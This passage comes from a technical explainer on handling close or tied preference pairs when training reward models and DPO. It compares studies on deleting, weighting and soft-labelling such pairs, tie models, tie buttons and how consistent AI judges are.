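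They attribute the poor results on close pairs to a known weakness of DPO. The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so training can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one falls further. This is especially likely when the two responses share most of their words. This reason for deleting close pairs does not apply to reward models, which only score text and do not write it.

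Instead of deleting the close pairs, Pang and colleagues changed how the model learns from them. They used DPO on the clear pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on the 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5, about 12 per cent of the data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given text, in this case the preferred response. The results for Llama-3-8B were mixed:

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
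|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Deleting hard pairs by Gao and colleagues' method | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| DPO, then fine-tuning on close pairs | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |

The combined method won on AlpacaEval 2 and lost on Arena-Hard, another set of questions graded by an AI judge. It was also very sensitive to the threshold. When the team fine-tuned on every pair with a rating difference below 1.5, about half of the data, the unadjusted win rate fell to 2.6 per cent, below the model's 10.2 per cent before any preference training.

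Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use the rejected response, so the model never learns which of the two was better. The improvement may have come only from the good writing in close pairs. If both messages to the landlord are good, imitating either will help. The team could have tested whether the preference mattered by fine-tuning a second model on the rejected responses from the same pairs. If that model did equally well, the labels on the close pairs contributed nothing.

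In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) train only on the pairs whose two responses have the smallest gap in implicit reward. They calculate the gap with a model that has already had preference training, then use the lowest 10 per cent of pairs to train a different model. They tested this for both reward models and DPO, on one dataset of human preferences and three synthetic ones. Training on the selected tenth beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5 per cent of cases.

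Their reasoning concerns how strongly each label moves the model during training. This is proportional to σ(−gap), which is 0.5 when the gap is zero, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.02 when it is 4. The model does gain little more from the clear pairs once it has learned them, but a label that an annotator chose at random on a close pair moves the model just as strongly as an informative one.

### Why the experiments disagree

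Qi and colleagues keep almost exactly the pairs that Gao and colleagues delete. The DPO loss falls steadily as the gap in favour of the label rises, so the pairs with the highest loss have the lowest gap. Both teams used UltraFeedback, and both report better results from their chosen subset than from the full dataset.

Part of the explanation is that the pairs with the lowest gaps are not the closest pairs. If a model strongly favours the longer message to the landlord, by 3 points, but the annotator chose the short one, the gap in favour of the label is −3.

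| Study | Measure of closeness | What happens to this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss on the label | Deleted among the first |
| Lin and colleagues | Absolute gap in reward | Kept as a clear pair |
| Qi and colleagues | Gap in favour of the label | Selected among the first |
| Pang and colleagues | Difference in AI judges' ratings | Depends on the ratings alone |

Pairs in which a reward model prefers the rejected response are common. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, it preferred the chosen response in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. If the model that Qi and colleagues used for selection disagreed with the labels as often, it would contradict the label of every pair in the lowest 10 per cent by reward gap. We could then learn little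 about near-ties from their results. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable, and their argument that the smallest gaps are the most informative depends on there being none.

The disagreement also depends on which model calculates the gap. Gao and colleagues use models trained on half of the same data, so a high loss means the label does not fit the pattern of the other labels. Qi and colleagues typically use a model trained on other data, so a low gap may identify something the model could still learn from this dataset.

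Deleting close pairs could improve a reward model even when annotators are careful. Careful annotators still often pick the response they value less on close pairs, so deleting those pairs removes most of their wrong labels. Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs reduced performance more in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than in the cleaner Argilla data. Deletion should help less if each close pair has several labels, because the errors then partly cancel.

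Some of the conflict may come from unstable results. In Gao and colleagues' own tests on Llama-3-8B, deletion beat plain DPO by 7 points on the length-adjusted score, but in Pang and colleagues' tests it lost by half a point. On a version of the same model that had already been trained further, Pang and colleagues report an unadjusted win rate of 1.1 per cent for deletion and 20.3 per cent for plain DPO. Such a low score suggests that training failed, perhaps because the settings did not suit the new model. The two teams also used different AI judges. An improvement of a few points on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence for or against deleting close pairs.

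### What an average score can hide

Supporters of filtering out close pairs can point to higher average scores, while critics worry that a reward model trained without them will be unable to judge close calls. Both could be right, because benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 measure the quality of a language model's answers, and those answers can improve overall even if the reward model ranks close pairs at random.

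Close pairs could still matter in training. As a language model improves, more of its responses to a prompt will be similar in quality, and the reward model has to score them. A reward model trained only on clear pairs might then stop giving a useful signal, or push the language model towards an irrelevant feature such as length.

Lin and colleagues' results fit both views. Their filtered reward models led to better language models, yet were no better at predicting human choices on 1,000 unfiltered test pairs. Filtering could have reduced accuracy on close pairs without changing overall accuracy. For example, if a fifth of the test pairs have a gap of 0.5 and filtering cuts accuracy on them from 62 per cent to 50 per cent, the same as guessing, a 3-point rise on the other pairs would keep the overall figure the same. Performance also tended to fall when the team kept less than about half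 the data, which they attribute to the reward model learning "a relatively simplified preference". They did not test that explanation, and the smallest of their three models did best with 40 per cent of the data.

Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering data can raise a model's average score while lowering its scores on some tasks, though they did not filter by closeness. Their first filter kept well-written prompts whose chosen response had a high reward and beat the rejected one. The resulting dataset was 37 per cent smaller than the best existing one, and the average over 14 benchmarks rose slightly for both models they tested. But scores fell by about a point for following precise instructions and about 2 points on a coding test. The filter had removed a large share of the requests for information and reasoning. When Djuhera and colleagues put back 20,000 examples, mostly in mathematics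 and coding, the losses disappeared. They noticed the losses only because they looked at each kind of task separately. The same check would work for filters that remove close pairs.

### Testing a reward model on close calls

A direct test would train one reward model on the filtered data and another on a random subset of the same size, then compare their accuracy on unfiltered test pairs grouped by closeness. The reward models' own scores would be a poor way to group the pairs, because filtering changes those scores. Repeated answers or the votes of many annotators would be better.

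With a gap of 0.5, even a perfect reward model will match a single human label only 62 per cent of the time. If 25 people each judge a pair with that gap, their majority will choose the better response about 90 per cent of the time, so majority labels make a better test. With single labels, reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 62 to 57 per cent would take about 1,500 close pairs per model. Testing both models on the same pairs would reduce that number.

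Accuracy does not measure whether the model is too confident, so the company tests its *calibration*. It groups test pairs by the probability the reward model gives to its preferred response, then checks how often people choose that response. If the model predicts 88 per cent and people agree 73 per cent of the time, it has doubled the true gap, which is the error that filtering for matching answers would cause. Lin and colleagues report that their filtered models had higher "calibrated accuracy", but this is the accuracy that the model's own scores predict. Actual accuracy barely changed, so filtering mainly made the models more confident, which is an improvement only if they were not confident enough before.

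A second calculation would distinguish overconfidence from a reduced ability to predict choices between close pairs. The company divides all the filtered model's score gaps by one number, chosen to fit a separate set of unfiltered pairs. If the model's predictions then match human choices at every level of closeness, filtering changed only the scale of the rewards. If its predictions for close pairs are still wrong, the model has failed to learn something about them.

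*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests how they score equally good answers. Its Ties set contains prompts with several correct answers, such as a request for a prime number between 10 and 20. The reward model should score 11, 13, 17 and 19 above 15, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that gives the correct answers 5.0, 4.8, 4.7 and 4.5 and the wrong one 1.0 meets both requirements. A model that gives the correct answers 6.0, 4.0, 3.0 and 1.5 still ranks them all above the wrong one, but it fails the second requirement because their scores are too spread out. Training a language model on those scores would teach it to favour 11 for no good reason.

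Ties counts for a sixth of the overall score on *RewardBench 2*, but some researchers leave it out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does so because Ties does not suit its scoring method, and leaving it out reduces the benchmark from 1,865 cases to 1,763. Ties cannot detect a model that exaggerates all preferences equally, because doubling every reward doubles both the gap and the spread. It also uses answers that are equally correct, while the two messages to the landlord are close because one merit offsets another.

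For pairs like those, a company can check how confident the reward model is when people call a pair a tie or disagree about it. *Diverging Preferences* reports this confidence for 500 held-out pairs from each of two datasets. Skywork-Reward, a reward model with 27 billion parameters, gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 84 per cent when annotators agreed on a winner and 76 per cent when most of them called the pair a tie. The ideal for ties is near 50 per cent, although the average will always be somewhat higher because it uses the higher-scored response in each pair.

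Disagreement between annotators caused a similar problem. The researchers trained one model to predict helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 on ties. This model learned from a single combined score for each response, which hid the disagreement.

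Training on every annotator's label corrected much of the reward model's exaggerated confidence but hardly improved its ability to tell ties from clear preferences. On MultiPref, the average probability fell from 79 to 67 per cent for agreed pairs and from 66 to 58 per cent for ties. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap roughly halved for both kinds of pair, so it remained about twice as large for agreed pairs as for ties.

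The researchers got better results when the reward model predicted a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A response that some people love and others dislike gets a wide range. This raised the model's score for telling disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Filtering out disputed pairs would remove the examples needed to train such a model. The public version of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets, already leaves out pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, so the researchers had to restore them for the study.

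### Weighting doubtful labels instead of deleting them

Deletion treats near-ties and mistakes on clear pairs the same way. Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted version of DPO is meant to reduce the influence of mistakes but not of close pairs. It first trains a model with ordinary DPO and compares each label with the model's preference. It gives full weight to labels that match that preference or contradict it only mildly, and less weight to labels that contradict it by more than a set limit. It then trains again with the new weights and repeats the process.

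In the language-model tests, the limit was 0.85 standard deviations of the model's gaps. A label that contradicts the model by half a standard deviation keeps a weight of 1, while one that contradicts it by two standard deviations gets a weight of about 0.66 on the first pass. The method then treats that second label as having about a 66 per cent chance of recording the true preference. An arbitrary choice on a near-tie normally keeps its full weight, because the model scores the two responses almost equally.

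In simulations where mistakes occurred only on clear pairs, as they would if a careful annotator occasionally clicked the wrong response, the method flagged 95 per cent of the wrong labels and fewer than 1 per cent of the right ones. When the researchers reversed labels at random on close and clear pairs alike, the method could not identify the reversals on close pairs, because they look the same as an annotator's ordinary wavering. It still cut the average error in the estimated preferences from 0.63 with plain DPO to 0.38.

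With real text, the flags were much less accurate. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, after reversing up to 30 per cent of the labels at random. The method flagged about 30 per cent of the reversed labels and 11 to 13 per cent of the others, so at least half of its flags were false alarms. Its answers nevertheless beat those of a model trained by plain DPO on the original labels, as judged by a separate reward model:

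| Labels reversed | Plain DPO | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

Finding the reversed labels cannot fully explain these scores, because the method missed most of them and beat plain DPO even when no labels were reversed. Another recent method did equally well while applying its corrections evenly to right and wrong labels. Some of the benefit may come from making the model less confident in general. Accuracy on the original preferences fell slightly while the win rate rose, which is another reason to test close comparisons separately.

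Luo and colleagues' theory gives another reason to keep close pairs, which is that only they show how strongly people prefer some features over others. Clear pairs just show which features people prefer. Margin losses and models that allow ties use other evidence of preference strength, such as ratings of how much better a response is.

Like GLAD, the method cannot distinguish mistakes from unusual preferences, so it may lower the weight of labels from someone with minority tastes. Luo and colleagues also warn that a minority of reversed labels can cause errors if they follow a pattern, because the model may learn the pattern in the first round of training and later rounds will then treat those labels as reliable. Showing the flagged pairs to the same annotators again would help in both cases, because they will usually correct careless mistakes but repeat unusual preferences.

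## Using flip rates and ties to measure preference strength

An annotator who sees the same comparison five times and picks the short message to the landlord four times probably prefers it, but not by much. A company can use all five answers to estimate the utility gap instead of deleting the one that disagrees.

### From repeated answers to a utility gap

If the annotator is attentive, the probability p of choosing A equals σ(βΔ), and the share of answers for A is an estimate of p. Rearranging gives

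Δ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

If four out of five answers favor A, p is 0.8 and the odds are 4 to 1. With β at 1, the estimated gap is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.

Five answers leave a lot of uncertainty. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95 per cent interval for p of 0.38 to 0.96. The gap could be from about −0.5 to 3.3, so the annotator might slightly prefer B or strongly prefer A. Narrowing the interval for the gap to half a point on either side would require showing the item nearly 100 times, and the annotator would remember it long before then.

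The formula fails when all five answers match, because the estimated gap is infinite. A common remedy is to add half an answer to each option's count. Five out of five then gives a gap of 2.4, and four out of five gives 1.1.

Lapses make preferences look weaker than they are. If an annotator clicks at random a fifth of the time and picks A in 80 per cent of all showings, they must pick A 87.5 per cent of the time when paying attention, which gives a gap of 1.95. A company can make this correction only if it has already measured the lapse rate on clear items. Differences in precision also distort the estimate, because an annotator with a β of 2 would pick A 80 per cent of the time with a gap of only 0.69.

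### Pooling items and annotators

Few annotators will ever see an item five times. If a company shows many similar items twice, it can estimate a typical gap from their flip rate f, by solving f = 2p(1 − p) for the larger value of p:

p = (1 + √(1 − 2f)) / 2

A flip rate of 32 per cent gives a p of 0.8 and so a gap of 1.39. The gap measures only the size of the preference, so the company still has to look at the answers to see which response the annotator prefers. The items also need to have similar gaps. If half the items were exact ties and the other half had a gap of 4, the overall flip rate would be 27 per cent and the estimated gap 1.7, which is wrong for every item.

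The company can also pool annotators. If 20 people each judge the landlord messages five times and 80 of the 100 answers favour A, the interval for the gap shrinks to between 0.9 and 1.9. This assumes that everyone has the same gap, but there would also be 80 answers for A if 16 people always chose A and four always chose B. The flip rate distinguishes the two cases, since it would be about 32 per cent in the first and zero in the second. In the second case, the 80 per cent measures how many people prefer A but not how strongly they prefer it.

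A compromise is to combine each annotator's answers with the group average. Suppose annotators choose the shorter message 60 per cent of the time on similar items, and the company gives that average the weight of ten answers. An annotator who chose the shorter message four times out of five would then be counted as choosing it ten times out of 15, a gap of 0.69. This makes the estimate steadier, but it pulls estimates for people with unusual tastes towards the majority. Collecting more answers from the same person reduces that pull.

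### Soft labels and margins

Once a company has an estimate of strength, the simplest way to train on it is with a *soft label*, a number between 0 and 1 that replaces the plain win or loss. If q is the estimated probability that the annotator picks A, and r is the reward model's current gap, r(A) − r(B), the penalty is

−q ln σ(r) − (1 − q) ln σ(−r)

Each training step changes the gap r in proportion to q − σ(r). With a soft label of q = 0.8, r stops changing at 1.39. With an ordinary label for A, q is 1, so training keeps widening the gap by smaller and smaller amounts. For a near-tie, q is close to 0.5, so training pulls the gap towards zero.

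Five separate labels, four of them for A, have the same effect as a soft label of 0.8 that counts five times. Soft labels are therefore no better than keeping every answer, unless the company uses a better estimate of q than the raw share, such as one pooled across similar items.

Another method is to add a *margin* to the penalty for the chosen response:

−ln σ(r − m)

Here r is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and m is larger for stronger preferences. A company might set m to 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better". Meta used such a loss for its Llama 2 models in 2023, with margins based on how strongly annotators said they preferred a response. It dropped the margin from Llama 3's reward model because it found that the margin helped less as the data grew. DPO with an offset, a 2024 variant of DPO, uses the same idea.

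A margin makes the model separate strong preferences further, but doesn't stop it from separating near-ties. For a gap r and margin m, the push to widen the gap is σ(m − r), which is always positive. Even with m at zero, a "slightly better" label keeps widening the gap as an ordinary label does. Margins also distort the gap fitted to repeated answers. If four answers favour A, one favours B and each has a margin of 1, the gap that minimises the total penalty is 2.15, compared with 1.39 without margins.

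A company can also give close pairs less weight. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to score Chinese paintings from its own earlier comparisons. Each comparison was weighted by the estimated gap between the two paintings, and the weight fell to zero as the gap did. This raised the correlation between the model's rankings and the experts' from 0.66 to 0.71. The weighting is reasonable when most small gaps are noise, as they may be here, because each estimate came from only about ten comparisons per painting. But near-ties then have almost no effect on training, which is close to deleting them.

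### Models that allow ties

The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent an annotator's judgment that two responses are about the same. Two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, add a tie as a third outcome.

Rao and Kupper assumed that people can't detect differences below some threshold, α. In their model,

P(A wins) = σ(r − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−r − α)

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. If α is zero, there are no ties and the model is Bradley-Terry. If α is 1.1, two equally good responses tie half the time.

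Davidson wanted the odds of A against B to remain e^r, as in Bradley-Terry, whatever the number of ties. That leads to

P(A wins) = e^(r/2) / (e^(r/2) + e^(−r/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(r/2) + e^(−r/2) + 2ν)

where ν sets how common ties are. With ν at 1, equal responses again tie half the time. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), which covers comparisons by AI judges, treats Davidson's model as two steps. The judge decides whether there is a winner and then, if so, which response it is. Rao and Kupper's model doesn't separate in this way.

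The difference between the models affects what happens when a company discards its ties. The table shows the gap that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model would learn if the true gap were 1 and equal responses tied half the time.

| What the company does with ties | Gap learned if Rao and Kupper are right | Gap learned if Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Counts each as half a win for both sides | 0.77 | 0.50 |
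| Makes annotators choose, and they guess | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Deleting ties exaggerates the estimated preference under Rao and Kupper's model but doesn't distort it under Davidson's. Forcing annotators to choose makes preferences look weaker than they are under both models. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove this effect of forced choices for Rao and Kupper's model, assuming that people pick at random when they see no difference. Chatbot rankings have commonly counted a tie as half a win, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls this practice a heuristic and uses Davidson's model instead.

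In training, a tie label pulls the two rewards together. The next table shows how strongly one label on a near-tie changes the reward gap under each method, both when the reward model scores the responses equally and when it scores A higher by 2. The tie models use the same settings as above.

| Label on the near-tie | Current gap of 0 | Current gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A wins, no margin | Widens, 0.50 | Widens, 0.12 |
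| A wins, margin of 1 | Widens, 0.73 | Widens, 0.27 |
| Soft label of 0.5 | No change | Narrows, 0.38 |
| Tie, Rao-Kupper | No change | Narrows, 0.67 |
| Tie, Davidson | No change | Narrows, 0.23 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested both tie models with DPO on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version as the winner, made the results worse. When they added the tied pairs using either tie model, the results were about as good as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the original one.

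This helps explain why developers discard close pairs. Chen and colleagues quote Meta's account of training Llama 3, in which DPO used only the pairs that annotators had labelled "better" or "significantly better". Deleting ties makes sense if developers would otherwise train on them as wins.

A model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs also gave nearly every tied pair a probability close to 0 or 1. On new translations, it correctly identified 87 per cent of clear pairs but only 33 per cent of ties. Training with the Rao-Kupper model raised the figure for ties to 72 per cent and lowered the figure for clear pairs to 75 per cent. These ties came from an automatic measure, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have wavered over them.

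The evidence from Liu, Ge and Zhu is weaker. They had two AI models look for ties among more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. One found 847 and the other 3,553, so ties made up at most about 2 per cent of the data. Training with the tie model clearly beat ordinary DPO only when the researchers left out most of the other pairs, so that ties made up a large part of the training set. They expected including ties to have little effect on the full dataset because it had so few.

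They also tried correcting the gaps in data that contained no ties. The accuracy of a very small model rose from 53 to 60 per cent, and a larger one beat ordinary DPO in 54 to 56 per cent of decided comparisons. The correction changes the size of each gap but never its direction, so the higher accuracy must come from the correction's effect on training and isn't evidence that the model measured preference strength better.

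### Stated strength

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response is much cheaper than showing them the item again. The main difficulty is that people use such scales differently. When experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues rated paintings from 1 to 5, one gave 10 per cent of the paintings either a 1 or a 5, while another gave 81 per cent of them one of those scores. Similarly, two annotators with equally strong preferences may choose different labels, one "much better" and the other "slightly better".

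A company can repeat a small number of comparisons to estimate the preference gap behind labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". If pairs that annotators call slightly better have a flip rate of 40 per cent, the typical gap is about 1.0. If pairs they call much better have a flip rate of 10 per cent, the typical gap is about 2.9. The company can then use those gaps to set soft labels for every item, including those that annotators saw only once. In the memory study, the mismatch rates of 41 and 26 per cent would give gaps of 0.9 and 1.7, but 75 comparisons are too few to rely on. The company should also check each annotator's flip rates, because a "much better" from a careless annotator is weak evidence of a large gap.

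### Tie buttons

A tie button is another easy way to gauge preference strength. It doesn't replace repeated comparisons, though, because people use it inconsistently even when they can't tell the options apart.

In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) showed 113 people pairs of lines and paid them more for choosing the longer one. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Participants judged each of 12 pairs five times with only two options and five times with a third option that let a computer toss a coin for them.

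On the closest pair, participants who had to choose picked the longer line 281 times and the shorter one 284 times, so they were guessing. Yet when they could leave the choice to the coin, they did so in only 105 of 565 trials. Only one of the 113 participants used the coin all five times, and 55 never used it. The researchers had told participants that one line was always longer, which probably discouraged some of them from using the coin. Even so, treating a single answer as a firm preference would have been wrong most of the time.

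Use of the coin also fell slowly as the pairs became easier. Participants who could use the coin did so in 19 per cent of trials on the closest pair and 14 per cent on a pair that differed by 9 pixels, even though people who had to choose were right on the 9-pixel pair 80 per cent of the time. A single tie is therefore only slight evidence that a pair is close. Davidson's model fits this pattern only roughly. If ν is set to give 19 per cent on the closest pair and the gaps are taken from the forced choices, the model predicts coin use of about 15 per cent at a difference of 9 pixels and 5 per cent at 30. Participants actually used the coin in 2 per cent of trials at 30 pixels.

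The results also support the assumption that people guess when they see no difference. If a computer's coin toss had decided every trial in which participants opted for one, they would have ended up with the longer line about 75.6 per cent of the time. When they had to choose for themselves, they picked the longer line 76.2 per cent of the time, so on average forcing a choice had almost the same effect as tossing a coin for each tie.

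People may use a tie option more readily when neither choice is wrong. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose one or more gift cards from menus. Anyone who chose everything on a menu would receive one of the cards at random, so they had no reason to do this unless they liked all of them equally. Participants chose both options on 16 per cent of the two-item menus, and 71 per cent of participants chose everything on at least one menu. Annotators, by contrast, lose nothing by marking a tie when they have a preference, and doing so may be the quickest way to get past two long responses.

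In the study of Chinese paintings, fifteen specialists compared pairs of paintings and could call any pair a tie. Their tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7 per cent, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too many ties obscure real differences in quality.

That may be true, but the consensus ranked all the paintings, including those of nearly equal quality. An expert who honestly called close pairs ties would have given less information about their order, and so could have ended up further from the consensus. Only five experts judged each kind of painting, and the researchers do not say how strong the relationship was. They gave each expert 30 pairs a second time, and the answers matched between 78 and 93 per cent of the time. Comparing those repeats with the tie rates would help distinguish carelessness from close comparisons. If experts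 who used ties often were also inconsistent on pairs that others found clear, carelessness would be the more likely explanation.

A company that uses a tie model should estimate a separate tie parameter (α or ν) for each annotator. Otherwise, it will treat one person's reluctance to use the tie button as evidence of strong preferences.

### Letting people defer

A company could also let annotators skip an item. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people chose from menus of two to five headsets. Half the participants had to choose every time, while the others could put off the decision at a small cost. Among those who could defer, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves from one menu to another, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose.

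Part of the difference arises because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After the researchers adjusted for how often random choices would pass the same test, the figures were 61 and 57 per cent. In another experiment with lotteries, the overall difference was not significant.

The benefit of being able to defer seems to depend on the person. Among people who described themselves as indecisive, 78 per cent were fully consistent if they could defer and 47 per cent if they couldn't. Among decisive people, the figures were almost the same, at 72 and 70 per cent. This suggests that forcing a choice creates some inconsistent answers, mainly from people who find the decision hard.

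For training data, however, a skip button works much like a consistency filter. The remaining choices are more consistent partly because the hard ones are missing. A company that offers the button should record which items people skip, and could show some of them again without the button. If annotators then choose each response about half the time, the skipped items are probably near-ties, although annotators who can't judge the content would produce the same result.

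### Repeated answers from AI judges

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges on 29 questions. For each question, each judge compared the same two responses 50 times and could declare a tie. The average flip rate was about 14 per cent, but the flips were concentrated in certain questions. The rate averaged 2.9 per cent on 14 questions and 23.6 per cent on the other 15.

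The paper defines a flip differently from the repeated judgments described so far. Its flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the most common one:

flip rate = 1 − (number of answers for the most common outcome / number of trials)

If a judge picks A 43 times and B seven times, the flip rate is 14 per cent. Two answers from that judge would differ about 24 per cent of the time, by the formula 2p(1 − p). Across all the questions, the average chance that two answers differ is lower, roughly a fifth, because most of the flips come from half the questions. The paper suggests that about one in seven verdicts would change on a second run, but that estimate is too low. One question had a flip rate of 56 per cent, which is possible only because ties count as a third outcome.

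The paper is also unclear about what A means. The order of the responses was random in each trial, but the paper describes A both as the response from a particular model and as whichever response came first. If A means the first response, a judge that always preferred the same text would appear to flip half the time, while one that always picked the first response would appear perfectly consistent. The low flip rates on many questions could then reflect bias towards the first response, and would be no use for measuring preference strength.

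Even with a clear definition, an AI judge's flip rate need not reflect how close people would find the responses. The rate also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent on the same responses. In the lapse-and-precision formula, temperature changes β but not Δ.

The judges also differed in which questions they flipped on. On ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 27 per cent. The two preferred different responses, or one declared a tie, on seven of the 29 questions. Rewording the instructions changed the most common verdict in five of 20 cases. Newer judges may be more consistent, but that wouldn't make their close calls match people's. For example, a judge that always favours longer answers will never flip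 on the landlord messages, even if human annotators are evenly divided.

An AI judge's flips probably contain some information about which comparisons are close for that judge. When the judges scored each response separately, many of the questions with almost equal scores had high flip rates. But in Lin and colleagues' earlier experiment, GPT-4's agreement with human labels rose much more steeply with the reward gap than its self-consistency did. Before using an AI judge's flip rates as soft labels, a company should have people and the judge each label the same few hundred items more than once, with the judge at a fixed temperature, and check whether both change their answers on the same items.

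### Whether a 75 per cent choice rate is a preference

All these methods assume that someone who picks A more often than B prefers A to some degree. A choice rate of 75 per cent gives a gap of 1.1 when β is 1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this interpretation can be right, but they point out two others. The annotator might have no preference, or might be reacting to something the reward model shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the responses.

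They also consider the reply that better statistical models could account for these differences, for example by giving each annotator and item its own parameters. They answer that the causes need different treatment, however many parameters the model has. A weak preference belongs in the training data, a non-attitude should count for little or nothing, and a reaction to wording calls for a better question. This seems right, but some causes are easier to model than they suggest.

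Order is the easiest to account for. If each order is shown equally often, a habit of picking the response on the left won't look like a preference, and the company can measure the two separately. Suppose someone picks A 90 per cent of the time when it is on the left and 60 per cent when it is on the right. Converting each rate to a gap gives 2.2 and 0.4. Their average, 1.3, is the strength of the preference, and A's position adds 0.9 when it is on the left or subtracts 0.9 when it is on the right.

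Testing the effect of wording requires several versions of the prompt that mean the same thing. If an annotator picks A every time with three versions and B every time with a fourth, the overall rate is 75 per cent, but the annotator is consistent within each version. Someone with a weak preference would pick A about three quarters of the time with each version. Showing each version two or three times would usually be enough to tell these extreme cases apart. In a supplementary survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13 per cent of annotators gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed only slightly in wording.

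Non-attitudes are harder to identify. Showing the same pair more times will rule out pure guessing. A person tossing a coin will favour one response in at least three of four showings 62 per cent of the time, but in at least 15 of 20 only 4 per cent of the time. More showings won't rule out a habit, such as usually picking the longer response to finish the task. A better test is to improve the less popular response, as with the two explanations of a tax rule, and see whether the choice rate changes.

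The company can also look at related items. Someone with a weak preference for short messages to landlords should lean the same way on messages to a bank or a school. If the preference strength estimated from those items predicts the 75 per cent rate, that rate probably reflects a real preference. The lottery and kidney experiments measured closeness this way, separately from the repeated choices. A habit of picking the shorter text would produce the same pattern, so the company should include a few items where the shorter response is clearly worse.

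None of these checks will detect an annotator who consistently answers a different question from the one the company meant. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both may have stable preferences, and the strengths estimated from their answers may be accurate. The company would have to interview the annotators, or compare how different groups use the word, to find out that they are judging different qualities.
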